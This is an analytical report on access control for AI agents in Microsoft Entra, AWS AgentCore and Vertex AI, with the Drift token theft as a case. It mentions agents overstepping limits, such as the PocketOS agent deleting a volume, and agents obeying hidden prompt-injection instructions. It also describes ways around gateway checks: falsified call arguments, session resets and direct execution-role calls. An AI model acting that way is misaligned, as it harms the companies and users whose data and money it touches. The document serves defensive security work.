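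When an agent acts on behalf of a user, it can do only what its permissions and the user's rights both allow. In Microsoft's example, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice can manage her calendar but no calendar that she couldn't manage herself, and its calendar permission does not let it read her mail. Alice consents to the access herself in this example, but in practice she can't consent on the agent identity, because agent identities do not support consent prompts. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* tells developers to have an administrator approve the permission on the blueprint. The agent then inherits the permission without prompting Alice.

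An agent with its own user account acts with that account's rights, regardless of the rights of the person asking for the work. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* limits the agent to the delegations that its agent identity has. Within those limits, what the agent can access depends on which groups administrators add it to and presumably on which files colleagues share with it.

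### One permission from declaration to token

Microsoft illustrates the permission system with Mateo, a developer who is building an agent to help new employees get started. The agent has to read user profiles and create tasks through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach data in Microsoft 365. The permission to read profiles takes this route, according to Microsoft:

1. Mateo lists the permission on the blueprint under "required resource access". This declares a need and grants nothing.
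2. Mateo adds Graph to the blueprint's inheritable permissions. This grants nothing either, but lets agents inherit whatever Graph permissions the blueprint principal receives.
3. An administrator reviews Mateo's list and consents to it on the blueprint principal, which grants the permission.
4. A business unit creates an agent identity from the blueprint. Nobody has to approve anything for this particular agent.
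5. The agent requests a token. Entra merges the inherited permissions with any that an administrator has granted directly to this agent, and writes the result into the token.

Without step 2, the administrator's approval would not apply to the agents. Step 1 is less essential, because an agent can later request a permission that Mateo never listed. If an administrator approves the request and the service is inheritable, every agent of that type gets the permission. The agents can therefore end up with more permissions than administrators saw on the initial list.

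The merging in step 5 decides what kind of control this is. Let B be the permissions that administrators have granted on the blueprint principal, I all the permissions of the inheritable services, and A the permissions that administrators have granted directly to one agent identity. The permissions T in its token are

T = (B ∩ I) ∪ A

The inheritable list I grants nothing and keeps some of B from reaching the agents. Because it has no effect on A, it is not a ceiling on an agent's total permissions. The inherited and direct permissions are both grants, so neither caps the other.

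Suppose Mateo's Paris office wants its agent to read profiles but not create tasks. Giving the agent a direct permission to read profiles would not stop it from creating tasks, because it would still inherit that permission. Paris would need its own blueprint, or Mateo would have to turn off inheritance and leave administrators to approve each office separately.

Real limits on what an agent can do have to come from elsewhere. When the agent acts for a user, it is limited by that user's rights. Microsoft also refuses to grant agents certain permissions, and a company can use Conditional Access, Entra's rules for sign-ins, to stop an agent from getting a token.

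### One approval for every agent of a type

Mateo's setup saves a company with many business units a good deal of work. The administrator reviews one request, and an office that opens next year can add its own agent without another review. An administrator can also withdraw a permission from all the sales assistants at once.

Mistaken grants also spread through inheritance. For each service, agents inherit either all the permissions of a given kind (delegated or application) or none, and Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* confirms that they automatically receive anything an administrator later grants on the blueprint principal. If the North American sales team wants its assistant to read mail and the administrator approves this on the blueprint principal, where the other permissions already are, the other four assistants can read mail too, as can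 any the company adds later. Compass Security also found an option, not documented in Microsoft's guide, to make single permissions inheritable.

The number of agents that one approval can reach depends on the platform. Microsoft limits outside management platforms that use their own permissions to 250 agents per blueprint, but sets no such cap for its own platforms, Foundry and Copilot Studio. One blueprint can let its agents inherit permissions for up to 60 services.

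An administrator can avoid the mail problem by granting the permission directly to the North American assistant. Microsoft describes a similar choice by Lin, who is building an agent for a small team of administrators to use on sensitive tasks. Lin declares the agent's powerful permissions but leaves them off the inheritable list, so each installation needs separate approval. In general, however, Microsoft calls it good practice to make a service inheritable whenever the agent will require one of its permissions, so that administrators don't have to approve each agent. This is reasonable for reading profiles, but Lin's extra approvals seem worthwhile for permissions to delete data or send it outside the company.

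### What Microsoft blocks, and what Compass Security could still assign

Microsoft bars agents from some kinds of access. It reasons that many powerful functions in Entra assume a human administrator "with careful intent", and that an agent could quickly cause far-reaching changes. An agent cannot be a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator, and it cannot have a custom role. In Graph, the blocked permissions include full control of all user accounts, applications and role assignments, and Entra refuses them even if an administrator tries to consent. A longer list from Microsoft also includes `Files.Read.All`.

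These blocks work as prohibitions, but they still allow agents broad access. Microsoft's list of roles that agents may have has more than 80 entries, including Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that agents can get only "lower privileged" roles.

In June 2026, Compass Security reported trying to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to agents. Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9%, and allowed the other 944. The percentage alone is a poor measure of safety, since many of the 944 are presumably harmless. More importantly, Compass classified six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous, and at least one of these had an effect similar to that of a permission Microsoft blocks.

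Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft lists the roles agents may have, but for Graph permissions it lists the ones they may not have, so a permission that nobody thought about is available. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default favors a list of what is allowed, although such a list takes more work to maintain, and developers would complain whenever it left out a harmless permission.

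The blocks also cover less of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where companies run servers and databases. Compass saw no restrictions on the Azure roles it could assign to agents, including Owner, which gives full control over a resource. An agent with that role on a production database could delete it, much as the PocketOS agent deleted a volume at Railway. Companies therefore have to limit agents' Azure roles themselves. Microsoft recommends assigning these roles for specific resources, such as a reader role on a single key vault (a store for secrets).

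### Shared credentials and hidden permissions

Each agent has its own permissions and logs, but agents created from the same blueprint share its credentials. Compass Security warns that anyone who obtains those credentials may be able to act as any of these agents. One leaked credential would expose all five sales assistants, even if their permissions were quite different. A company can limit this risk by making separate blueprints for its more sensitive agents, though this requires more approvals. Microsoft advises against using stored secrets in production and prefers managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and replaces automatically.

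When an agent comes from an outside vendor, the blueprint and its credentials may stay in the vendor's tenant, while the agent and its permissions are in the customer's. The customer then depends on the vendor to protect the credentials. Compass recommends checking the agent's publisher and purpose before consenting, and withholding high-impact permissions unless there is a clear need and suitable monitoring.

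Compass also ran roughly 460 tests of who could change these objects, of which 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owners and two administrator roles could make every change to the blueprint that Compass tried, including adding credentials. Sponsors could add other sponsors but otherwise had no technical control. A company should therefore not assume that an agent's sponsor can do much to control the agent in an emergency.

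The second structural problem is that administrators can't see an agent's inherited permissions on the agent itself, either in Entra's admin center or through Graph. If an administrator opened the Paris copy of Mateo's agent, it would seem to have no permissions, even though it can read employee profiles. Microsoft's documentation acknowledges that inherited permissions are visible only in the token. According to Compass, an administrator who wants to work them out beforehand has to combine the blueprint's settings with the grants on the blueprint principal. Compass offers a free tool that does this.

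This seems the hardest part of the design to defend. Companies find excess access by regularly reviewing what each account can do, and a reviewer who looks only at the agent could conclude that it has no access and approve it. Entra already merges the two sets of permissions whenever it issues a token, so it should be able to show administrators the merged set.

Compass did its research in about two weeks, did not consider Conditional Access, and cautioned that the product was changing quickly. Its finding that every blueprint principal could create new agent identities has since become outdated. Microsoft had documented that nobody could revoke this permission, but Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, reported that Microsoft would stop granting it automatically from 4 November 2026, with the rollout due to finish later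 that month. Administrators now have to grant it explicitly, and agents that relied on the automatic grant may fail to create others.

The same update loosened another control by letting employees without administrator rights register blueprints, unless an administrator changes the setting. Registering a blueprint does not give its agents access to anything, because the permissions still need consent. But the change probably means more requests for administrators to review and more blueprints whose credentials someone has to manage.

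### Borrowed, separate and combined identities

An agent that borrows an employee's login can't exceed that employee's rights, but gets all of them. An agent with a separate identity can have much narrower rights, but employees might use it to get things they could not get themselves. A combined identity allows only what the agent and the user are both permitted to do.

*Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role*, a proposal for the open-source website software Drupal, would apply the combined rule whenever someone uses an agent through a chatbot. If the agent can write articles but the person can't, the agent would have to refuse a request to write one. For scheduled jobs, the agent's own permissions would normally apply. The proposal was prompted by unattended agents running as anonymous visitors, without the permissions they needed for their work.

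Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) tested what can happen when an authorization decision doesn't take the user's rights into account. Okta, which sells identity software, set up a server with salary data and three permissions: to read one's own salary, to read everyone's, and to change salaries. Charlie, an engineer, was entitled only to the first. When Okta gave his assistant the identity of an ordinary service application, the assistant requested and received access to everyone's salary, and it could also get permission to change salaries. When the assistant had its own agent identity and the request identified both the agent and Charlie, the authorization server refused.

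Okta is only partly right to blame the service application for the failure. The token that exposed everyone's salary also identified Charlie, so the salary server could have looked up his rights and refused the request. Okta's test is strong evidence that something has to check the user's rights, but weaker evidence that companies need Okta's method.

The test also included Bob, the chief financial officer, who may read and change every salary. Both versions of the assistant gave Bob all three permissions, which Okta counts as correct behavior. It is correct if the aim is to keep agents within their users' rights, but Bob's assistant could then change anyone's pay because of a misunderstanding or an instruction hidden in a document. Limiting an agent to its user's rights gives little protection when the user has broad rights. In the PocketOS case, which Okta uses as a comparison, binding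 the agent to the token's owner would still have allowed the deletion because the token already had that owner's access.

The best reason to trust an agent less than its user is that it can find ways of doing a task that nobody foresaw when granting the permissions. Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, argues this in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* and concludes that an employee's authorization should not pass to the agent automatically. Scott has a commercial interest in this argument because Immuta sells software that controls access to data, but the AWS disruption fits it well. Some products already restrict agents in this way. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes "role masking", which keeps an agent within its intended scope even when a highly privileged user runs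 it.

There are decent arguments against giving an agent fewer permissions than its owner. A research assistant is useful largely because it can read what its owner can read, and the owner has to do by hand whatever the agent isn't allowed to do. Someone also has to decide which permissions to withhold from each agent, and withholding too many may push employees back to sharing their own logins with agents. Limited permissions also don't prevent mistakes in the work an agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent that can edit only Alice's calendar can still delete all her meetings.

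On balance, the case for lower trust is convincing for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, but less convincing for reading. Even read access needs some care, because permissions that are harmless in separate systems can cause problems when combined. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole.

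Entra can already give an agent less access than its user, as with Alice's calendar, but it assigns permissions to the agent rather than to the task. Scott suggests asking vendors what happens when an authorized agent requests data it doesn't need for its current task. Entra's permission merging would not stop the request if the permission is in the token and the user has the right.

### A stable identity with temporary access

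Microsoft's July 2026 advice addresses part of this gap. It describes how an agent typically gathers access. A team gives the agent a broad reader role because its first job only involves reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they grant wider access than they intended instead of redesigning the role, and nobody removes the excess later.

Microsoft recommends giving agents minimal standing permissions and elevating them temporarily when they need more. An agent's identity should stay the same. Creating a new one for every task would separate tasks more thoroughly, but it would make it harder for a company to know who owns the agent, what it did last month and which account to disable in an emergency. Simons's short-lived agents are compatible with this, because even an agent that runs for two weeks can keep one identity throughout.

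With temporary elevation, an agent that needs write access for ten minutes a day would have it for about 0.7% of the time. For the rest of the day, a stolen token or a mistaken decision could do much less harm. But temporary elevation doesn't protect against mistakes during those ten minutes, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The extra access therefore has to be limited in scope as well as time. Microsoft suggests separate roles for reading and writing, limits on which resources and data each role covers, and an additional approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data.

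If software grants elevated access automatically, nobody has to wait for approval, but an agent acting on a hidden instruction may be able to get that access as easily as one doing its job. Microsoft also warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

On 17 November 2026, after the advice came out, Microsoft (2026) announced its own tool for this, an extension of Privileged Identity Management to AI agents. Privileged Identity Management gives people elevated roles for limited periods. The extension is in preview.

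Bertram's *Entra Agent IDs* (2026) found in early November that basic agent identities were available in any Entra tenant, while features for detecting risky agents and managing an agent's lifecycle were still in preview. Conditional Access for agents, which sets rules that can refuse an agent's sign-in, requires an extra license, either for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, or for the Microsoft 365 E7 package. Microsoft scheduled this requirement to begin in July (*New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents*, 2026). Without the extra license, a company can still give each agent its own account and permissions.

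## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: company ceilings, agent roles and rules on each tool call

Microsoft Entra controls which permissions go into an agent's token, but it does not examine each call the agent makes with it. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running AI agents, adds a check on each tool call. Companies run AgentCore agents inside their ordinary AWS accounts, so AWS's older controls on accounts and roles apply to them too. The check on tool calls is the newest layer. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the check's full release on 3 March and emphasized that security and compliance teams can set the rules without changing the agent's code.

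### Two ceilings, two roles and a policy

A service control policy sets a ceiling on what the roles in a company's AWS accounts, or in a group of those accounts, can do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that if a policy anywhere above an account blocks a permission, nobody in the account can use it, even with full administrator rights. According to Sonrai Security's *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have*, one statement denying all AgentCore actions blocks the platform in every account the policy covers, and a company can exempt particular identities. The ceiling does not apply to the management account, from which a company administers its other accounts, so an agent running there would have no company ceiling. One mistake in a service control policy can lock people out of important services across the company, so AWS advises testing a new policy on a few accounts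 at a time.

A permissions boundary limits the permissions one role can have. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends one for every agent role, because the limit still applies if someone later grants the role more permissions. This matters most for an agent that can edit permissions, since without a boundary it could grant itself more. Many companies probably don't do this yet, as boundaries on every agent role first appear at level four of the five-level maturity scale in AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*.

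The agent's program runs under an execution role, which typically grants it permission to call a language model, write logs and fetch the software image it runs from. For a single task, AWS recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and carry a session policy. This policy is a further ceiling that limits the credentials to the part of the role the task needs.

An AgentCore gateway, a service that sits between agents and their tools, also has a role that grants it permissions. According to AWS's *Set up permissions for AgentCore Gateway*, the gateway uses this role to act for whoever sent the request. Each gateway has only one such role, which has to cover all the tools behind it. If a retailer puts its refund and payroll tools behind the same gateway, the gateway can operate both, whichever agent is calling. Without a check on each call, the gateway could easily become a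 confused deputy, using its own permissions to do something the caller isn't allowed to do. AWS also recommends passing the user's identity to the tools so that they can apply the user's own limits.

Administrators write the rules for this check in a policy and attach it to the gateway. Each rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, but the policy as a whole is a ceiling on the gateway's role, so a `permit` rule cannot give the role new permissions. For example, a rule permitting refunds has no effect if the role cannot operate the refund tool.

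| Layer | What it applies to | Grant or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Service control policy | All roles in the accounts it covers | Ceiling |
| Permissions boundary | One role | Ceiling |
| Agent's execution role | What the agent's program does directly on AWS | Grant |
| Gateway's role | What the gateway does for its callers | Grant |
| Gateway policy | Each tool call sent through the gateway | Ceiling, made of permit and forbid rules |

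Let S be the actions that the service control policies allow, X the execution role's grants, B the boundary on that role, W the gateway role's grants and P the calls that the gateway policy allows. If the tools run on AWS and the gateway's role has no boundary of its own, the agent's effective permissions are

E = S ∩ [(X ∩ B) ∪ (W ∩ P)]

The agent can act directly under its execution role or through the gateway, and P limits only what it does through the gateway. The agent can therefore bypass even well-written refund rules if its execution role also has permission to use the refund tool.

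### How the gateway decides

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for checking tool calls at one central point, because checks written into each tool become hard to audit as the number of tools grows.

To use a tool, an agent sends the gateway an MCP request and a token that identifies the user. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway converts these into an authorization request with four parts. The principal is the user named in the token, with other facts from the token, such as the user's job role, attached as tags. The action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The context contains the call's arguments, such as an order number and an amount.

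The gateway then checks this request against rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. AWS's account policies also refuse requests by default and let prohibitions override permissions.

The gateway also applies the policy when an agent requests the list of tools. It leaves out any tool that the policy would always block, so the model doesn't waste steps on it. AWS says this eliminates a whole class of risk, since a model can't call a tool it has no information about. That seems a little overstated, because a model could find a tool's name in a document, though the gateway would still check the call and refuse it.

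These checks are fast. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that evaluating a Cedar policy takes under one millisecond, and Amazon promised checks "in milliseconds" when it launched the feature. The first figure excludes the trip through the gateway, but even several milliseconds would hardly matter when a model often takes seconds to choose its next step.

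### Three refund requests

Suppose a retailer wants its agent to issue refunds under $500, but never on orders more than 90 days old. The two rules below are adapted from AWS's examples, with shortened names and the order's age given in days.

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refunds"
) when { context.input.amount < 500 };

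forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refunds"
) when { context.input.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 on a 20-day-old order | Matches | Does not match | Allowed |
| $700 on a 20-day-old order | Does not match | Does not match | Refused by default |
| $300 on a 120-day-old order | Matches | Matches | Refused by the forbid rule |

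Adding a `permit` rule can reverse only one of the two refusals. If the retailer permits supervisors to refund up to $1,000, a supervisor's $700 request will succeed. The refund on the 120-day-old order will still be refused, because the `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. The retailer could base the supervisor rule on the job role in the token, and limit ordinary clerks to $100 the same way. This would restore the clerk's limit, which is lost when a refund service receives only the agent's credential.

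The model fills in the arguments of a tool call, including the refund amount and the order's age. If it understates the amount, the customer gets a smaller refund, because the refund tool pays whatever the call specifies. But if it understates the order's age, by mistake or because of a hidden instruction, the `forbid` rule doesn't match and the refund goes through. AWS's own version of the rule has the same weakness because it takes the order date from the arguments. AWS does point out that the model cannot alter facts in the token, such as a customer's tier.

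The retailer could fix this by looking up the date in its order database. Cedar cannot query a database, but AgentCore lets a company run its own code, called an interceptor, before the gateway evaluates the policy. In AWS's example, an insurer wants users in the EU to see claim totals but not open individual claims. An interceptor finds the user's location and adds it to the request, and a Cedar rule then uses it to allow or block the request. An interceptor takes longer than Cedar because its code has to start and run, and AWS gives no typical figure for the delay. The company also has to maintain the interceptor and redeploy it to change it, whereas an emergency `forbid` rule takes effect as soon as it is added.

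The insurer's policy first permits every signed-in user to call every tool, then forbids particular calls. This is quick to write, but it has the same weakness as Entra's list of blocked permissions. If the insurer adds a tool for changing claims, any signed-in user can call it until someone adds a rule forbidding it.

Software can analyze Cedar rules mathematically, which is an advantage over ordinary program code. AWS's analysis tool can detect a rule that never permits anything, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition so that it blocks them only above 200 units. An order for 73 units would now get the discount, so the tool reports the new version as more permissive, although a reviewer might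 think the added condition made the rule stricter.

Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. The analysis tool then checks the result and can find contradictions and rules that allow everything, but it can't detect a mistaken value, such as 500 typed instead of 50.

### What the gateway cannot check

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the policy covers traffic through AgentCore gateways, so it does not limit calls the agent makes directly, using its execution role or a credential it has found elsewhere. AWS's description of the gateway as a checkpoint the model can't circumvent is true only if the company has closed these other routes. For the refund tool, the company would have to give the necessary permission to the gateway's role and to no agent's execution role.

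The gateway also has no information about why the agent is making a call. If a customer wants a refund on order 7731 and the agent refunds $300 on order 7713, the call satisfies both rules as long as order 7713 is recent. The company can block some unintended calls with further rules. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes one that lets an agent transfer money only to an account it has already looked up in the same session. That rule would stop a transfer to an account number the model had invented, but it wouldn't stop an agent that follows an attacker's instructions to look up the attacker's account and then pay it.

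AWS has tried to address some of these attacks by inspecting the content of calls. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that companies can screen tool calls and their results for prompt injection and sensitive data. The screening produces a score, and a policy can refuse calls based on it. A policy can check exactly whether a refund is under $500, but a score for prompt injection is an estimate, so any threshold is likely to miss some attacks and block some legitimate work.

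Harm from many small calls is easier to prevent, but Cedar can't do it alone because it evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. Under the two refund rules, the gateway would allow an agent to issue ten refunds of $490 on ten recent orders, for a total of $4,900.

### Keeping a running total

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes rules that require an earlier approval, limit the number of calls or keep a running total. AgentCore stores the history these rules need, and a rule can use at most the last 24 hours of it. If the retailer forbade any refund that would bring the day's total to $1,000 or more, the agent could issue two refunds of $490, but the gateway would refuse a third because it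 would bring the total to $1,470.

Such a rule is easy to get wrong. In AWS's example, an agent with a $5,000 limit sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished and the total is zero each time. A version that differs by one word adds up requested transfers instead, so it counts $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 and refuses the third.

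The bigger limitation is that the total covers only one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session resets the total to zero. AWS states that this type of limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The limit is more useful if the retailer's own software assigns the identifier, for example one per clerk per day, and the model cannot change it. Even then, an agent that can run arbitrary code and send its own requests to the gateway might get around the limit.

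Rules about history have other drawbacks. InfoQ reports that evaluation can slow down as the history grows, and that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these conditions. The company therefore loses the mathematical checks on some of its most complicated rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that changing one of the rules ends the sessions in progress, so agents start again with an empty history.

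AgentCore can also limit how fast each user consumes resources across all the tools behind a gateway. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes limits on requests, on the text a model processes and on open connections, measured per second or per minute. These limits can contain an agent stuck in a loop, but they don't track how much money it pays out. An agent issuing one $490 refund a minute would stay under most sensible limits and pay out $705,600 in a day.

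The refund service itself could probably keep the most dependable total of refunds, because it would count every refund, regardless of the session or whether the call came through the gateway. Someone would have to build this, and on a busy day a limit on the total could block legitimate refunds until a person raised it.

### Starter roles that covered the whole account

All of this depends on someone writing suitable roles. AWS's starter toolkit, a command-line program for setting up AgentCore agents, could create the execution role automatically. In April 2026, Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* reported that these roles gave an agent access to resources across the whole AWS account. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI agents.

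According to Unit 42, an agent with the default role could:

- read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent in the account
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, which have their own roles and may have more access than the agent
- download the software images of other agents and of unrelated programs
- start any other agent in the account

If a retailer set up a refund agent and a personnel agent in the same account with these defaults, anyone who took control of the refund agent might be able to read employees' conversations with the personnel agent. The attacker would also need the identifier of the personnel agent's memory, but Unit 42 found that the default permissions could expose it. Unit 42 called the arrangement "Agent God Mode", which is somewhat exaggerated because the permissions didn't amount to full administrator rights. Still, Unit 42's examples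 support its main claim that the defaults did little to separate one agent from another.

Unit 42 told AWS about the problem in November 2025. AWS later added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It also told Unit 42 that the roles have a "flat permission structure" and that nobody should ever use them in production.

This reasonably describes what the roles were for, but it relies heavily on developers reading the documentation. A role doesn't change when a project moves from testing to production, and if the agent works, nothing prompts the developer to replace the role. AWS added the warning only after Unit 42's report. Unit 42 did not say how many companies had used the defaults in production, and its attack starts from an already compromised agent.

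A boundary limiting the role to the agent's own resources would have helped, but a policy on the gateway would not have, because the agent had these permissions directly. Companies could also have put sensitive agents in separate AWS accounts, since the broad permissions applied only to resources in the same account. Each extra account is more work to manage, but the separation would not depend on every developer writing roles carefully.

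AWS now recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects. The example execution role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* no longer covers other agents' memories or code interpreters, but as of December 2026 it still lets an agent download any software image in the account and region. It also lets the agent obtain a token for a user by supplying the user's identifier, without proof that the user has signed in. AWS advises companies there to deny that permission in production whenever they have proper sign-in tokens. A developer who copies the example without reading this advice would leave a gap in any control that relies on knowing who the user is.

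The default role for gateways has also changed. In April 2026, AWS's *Authorization for the default gateway and target created by the AgentCore CLI* described a role that could run every function in AWS Lambda, a service many companies use to run small programs. Newer AWS documentation describes a role with narrower permissions for the gateway's own tools.

### Google's default service agent

Unit 42 found a similar problem in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running agents. In *Double Agents*, its researchers deployed a deliberately malicious agent. By default, Vertex AI ran it under a service agent, a service account that Google manages. The researchers obtained this account's credentials and could read all the data in the customer project's storage buckets, whether or not the agent needed it. The credentials also let them download restricted software images belonging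 to Google.

The credentials also carried very broad OAuth scopes, covering services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The researchers didn't gain access to anyone's mail this way, because an agent would also have needed permissions in those services, which Google does not grant by default. But the scopes set a ceiling far too high to offer any protection if someone later granted an agent too many permissions. Unit 42 considered this a structural weakness because customers couldn't edit the scopes.

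Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It recommended that customers replace the default account with their own service account, limited to what the agent needs. Google also confirmed that other controls prevented the service agent from altering the production images, so the researchers could read Google's software but could not have changed what other customers run. Unit 42 notes that Google has since changed the deployment process and that the original test code may no longer work.

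AWS's toolkit created a role in an account the customer controlled, where an administrator could open the role and see the wildcards. Google's service agent was an account that the customer did not control, had not created and might not have known about, so documentation was a larger part of the remedy. Both companies mainly advised customers to supply their own narrower identity. Customers who accepted the defaults would still have had to discover the problem and fix it themselves.

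### Why easy setup produces broad defaults

A setup tool has to create a role before anyone has seen the agent work. The developer may not yet know which databases or tools the agent will use, and if the role is too narrow, the first thing the developer sees is an error. A role that covers everything avoids this problem and works for every project. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* advertises automatic role creation under the heading "Instant Setup" and says that one command creates everything the developer needs.

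Some resources don't exist yet when the tool creates the role. For example, AWS recommends restricting a gateway's role so that only that gateway can use it. The restriction needs the gateway's identifier, which doesn't exist until someone creates the gateway, and creating the gateway requires a role. AWS tells developers to leave the restriction out at first and add it afterwards. The agent works just as well without the restriction, so developers can easily forget to add it.

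These reasons don't explain all of the excess. The starter toolkit knew the agent's name, so it could probably have filled it in and let the role download only that agent's image, as the role in AWS's production advice does. In AWS's documentation, the role that builds the image is limited to a single repository, but the role that runs the agent can read all of them. Sharing stored conversations between agents is useful in some projects, but developers could switch it on when they need it.

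Roles also gain permissions after setup, much as Microsoft describes agents gathering access. AWS warns that teams often respond to an access-denied error by adding the missing permission without asking whether the agent should have it. The person who sees the error usually has a task to finish, and a narrow role helps only if something goes wrong later.

Narrow permissions can cause confusing errors too. According to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*, a gateway's role needs three permissions to check its policy. The newer command-line tool does not add them, so an administrator has to. Without them, the gateway refuses every call, even those the policy permits. This is the safe way to fail, but an administrator who doesn't know about the three permissions may suspect the policy and start loosening its rules.

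### Narrowing a role from its logs

AWS's main remedy for a broad role is to observe which permissions the agent uses and remove the others. AWS CloudTrail records the requests that a role makes to AWS services. IAM Access Analyzer uses these records to generate a draft policy containing the permissions the role has used. The administrator reviews the draft, replaces the broad policy, and sets a permissions boundary to cap the permissions that later changes can grant. AWS recommends repeating the review every quarter. At the company level, administrators can also check which services each account has used and tighten the service control policies to match.

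The same approach works for rules on tool calls. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the gateway records the calls a policy would have refused but doesn't block them. The company can find and correct mistaken refusals before it switches to `ENFORCE`. Until then, the policy doesn't stop the agent from doing harm, so `LOG_ONLY` is best used with test data or an agent that can't do much damage. AWS also warns that if the gateway lacks one of the three permissions, problems may stay hidden until enforcement begins.

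Logs are a much better starting point than guesswork, but they record what an agent did, not what it should have done. If the refund agent has been reading customer addresses unnecessarily, the proposed policy will include that access. Logs can also miss rare tasks, as in Cyera's 90-day window. The agent then loses permissions it will need later, and the resulting errors may lead someone to restore the broad role. Both problems also affect ordinary programs, but a script behaves more predictably, so a few weeks of its logs are more likely to be representative.

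AWS criticizes companies for reviewing agents only once a year, as they do employees, because an agent's permissions can drift much faster when someone adds tools or changes its prompts. A quarterly review is better, but a developer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. It would make sense to also review the role whenever a tool is added, while the developer still remembers what it is for.

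Even an accurate log produces a single role that covers everything the agent did during the period, with no limits for individual tasks. Session policies can add those limits, but someone has to write one for each kind of task or use software that has a model write it.

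## The Salesloft Drift token theft and how authority passes between agents

When a company connects an outside vendor's agent to its systems, the vendor usually stores a token that grants access to them. Managing its own roles and credentials carefully then protects the company only partly. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Companies use Salesforce to store sales and support records.

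### What the Drift tokens opened

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors. Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My* describes a connection that sent leads, contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce, and could fetch lists of accounts from it. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), an administrator or another user with sufficient privileges has to approve such a connection. The outside application then uses OAuth tokens, so nobody has to sign in again.

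According to announcements in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later got into Drift's AWS environment, where they took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities. They then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems. The attackers didn't have to trick Drift's chatbot, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from whoever presented them.

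Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. One confirmed victim was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which had used Drift only to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attackers nevertheless took the text of its customers' support cases. Customers had sometimes pasted secrets into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

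The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, concluded that Drift's access went far beyond what a chatbot needs. Drift's list of synchronized data is consistent with this, since it doesn't include support cases. Both Drift and its customers could have limited this access. In its guide, Drift told customers to set up a Salesforce user for the integration and give it the right permissions, and warned that mistakes in this step were among the most common problems. An administrator whose synchronization keeps failing is likely to add permissions until it works, much as AWS warns that teams do after an access-denied error.

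Long-lived access also helped the thieves. Companies often treat an OAuth approval as something to "set and forget", according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so the access remains after it is no longer needed. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026) explains that the requests looked like ordinary automation and set off no sign-in alarms because they came through an approved integration.

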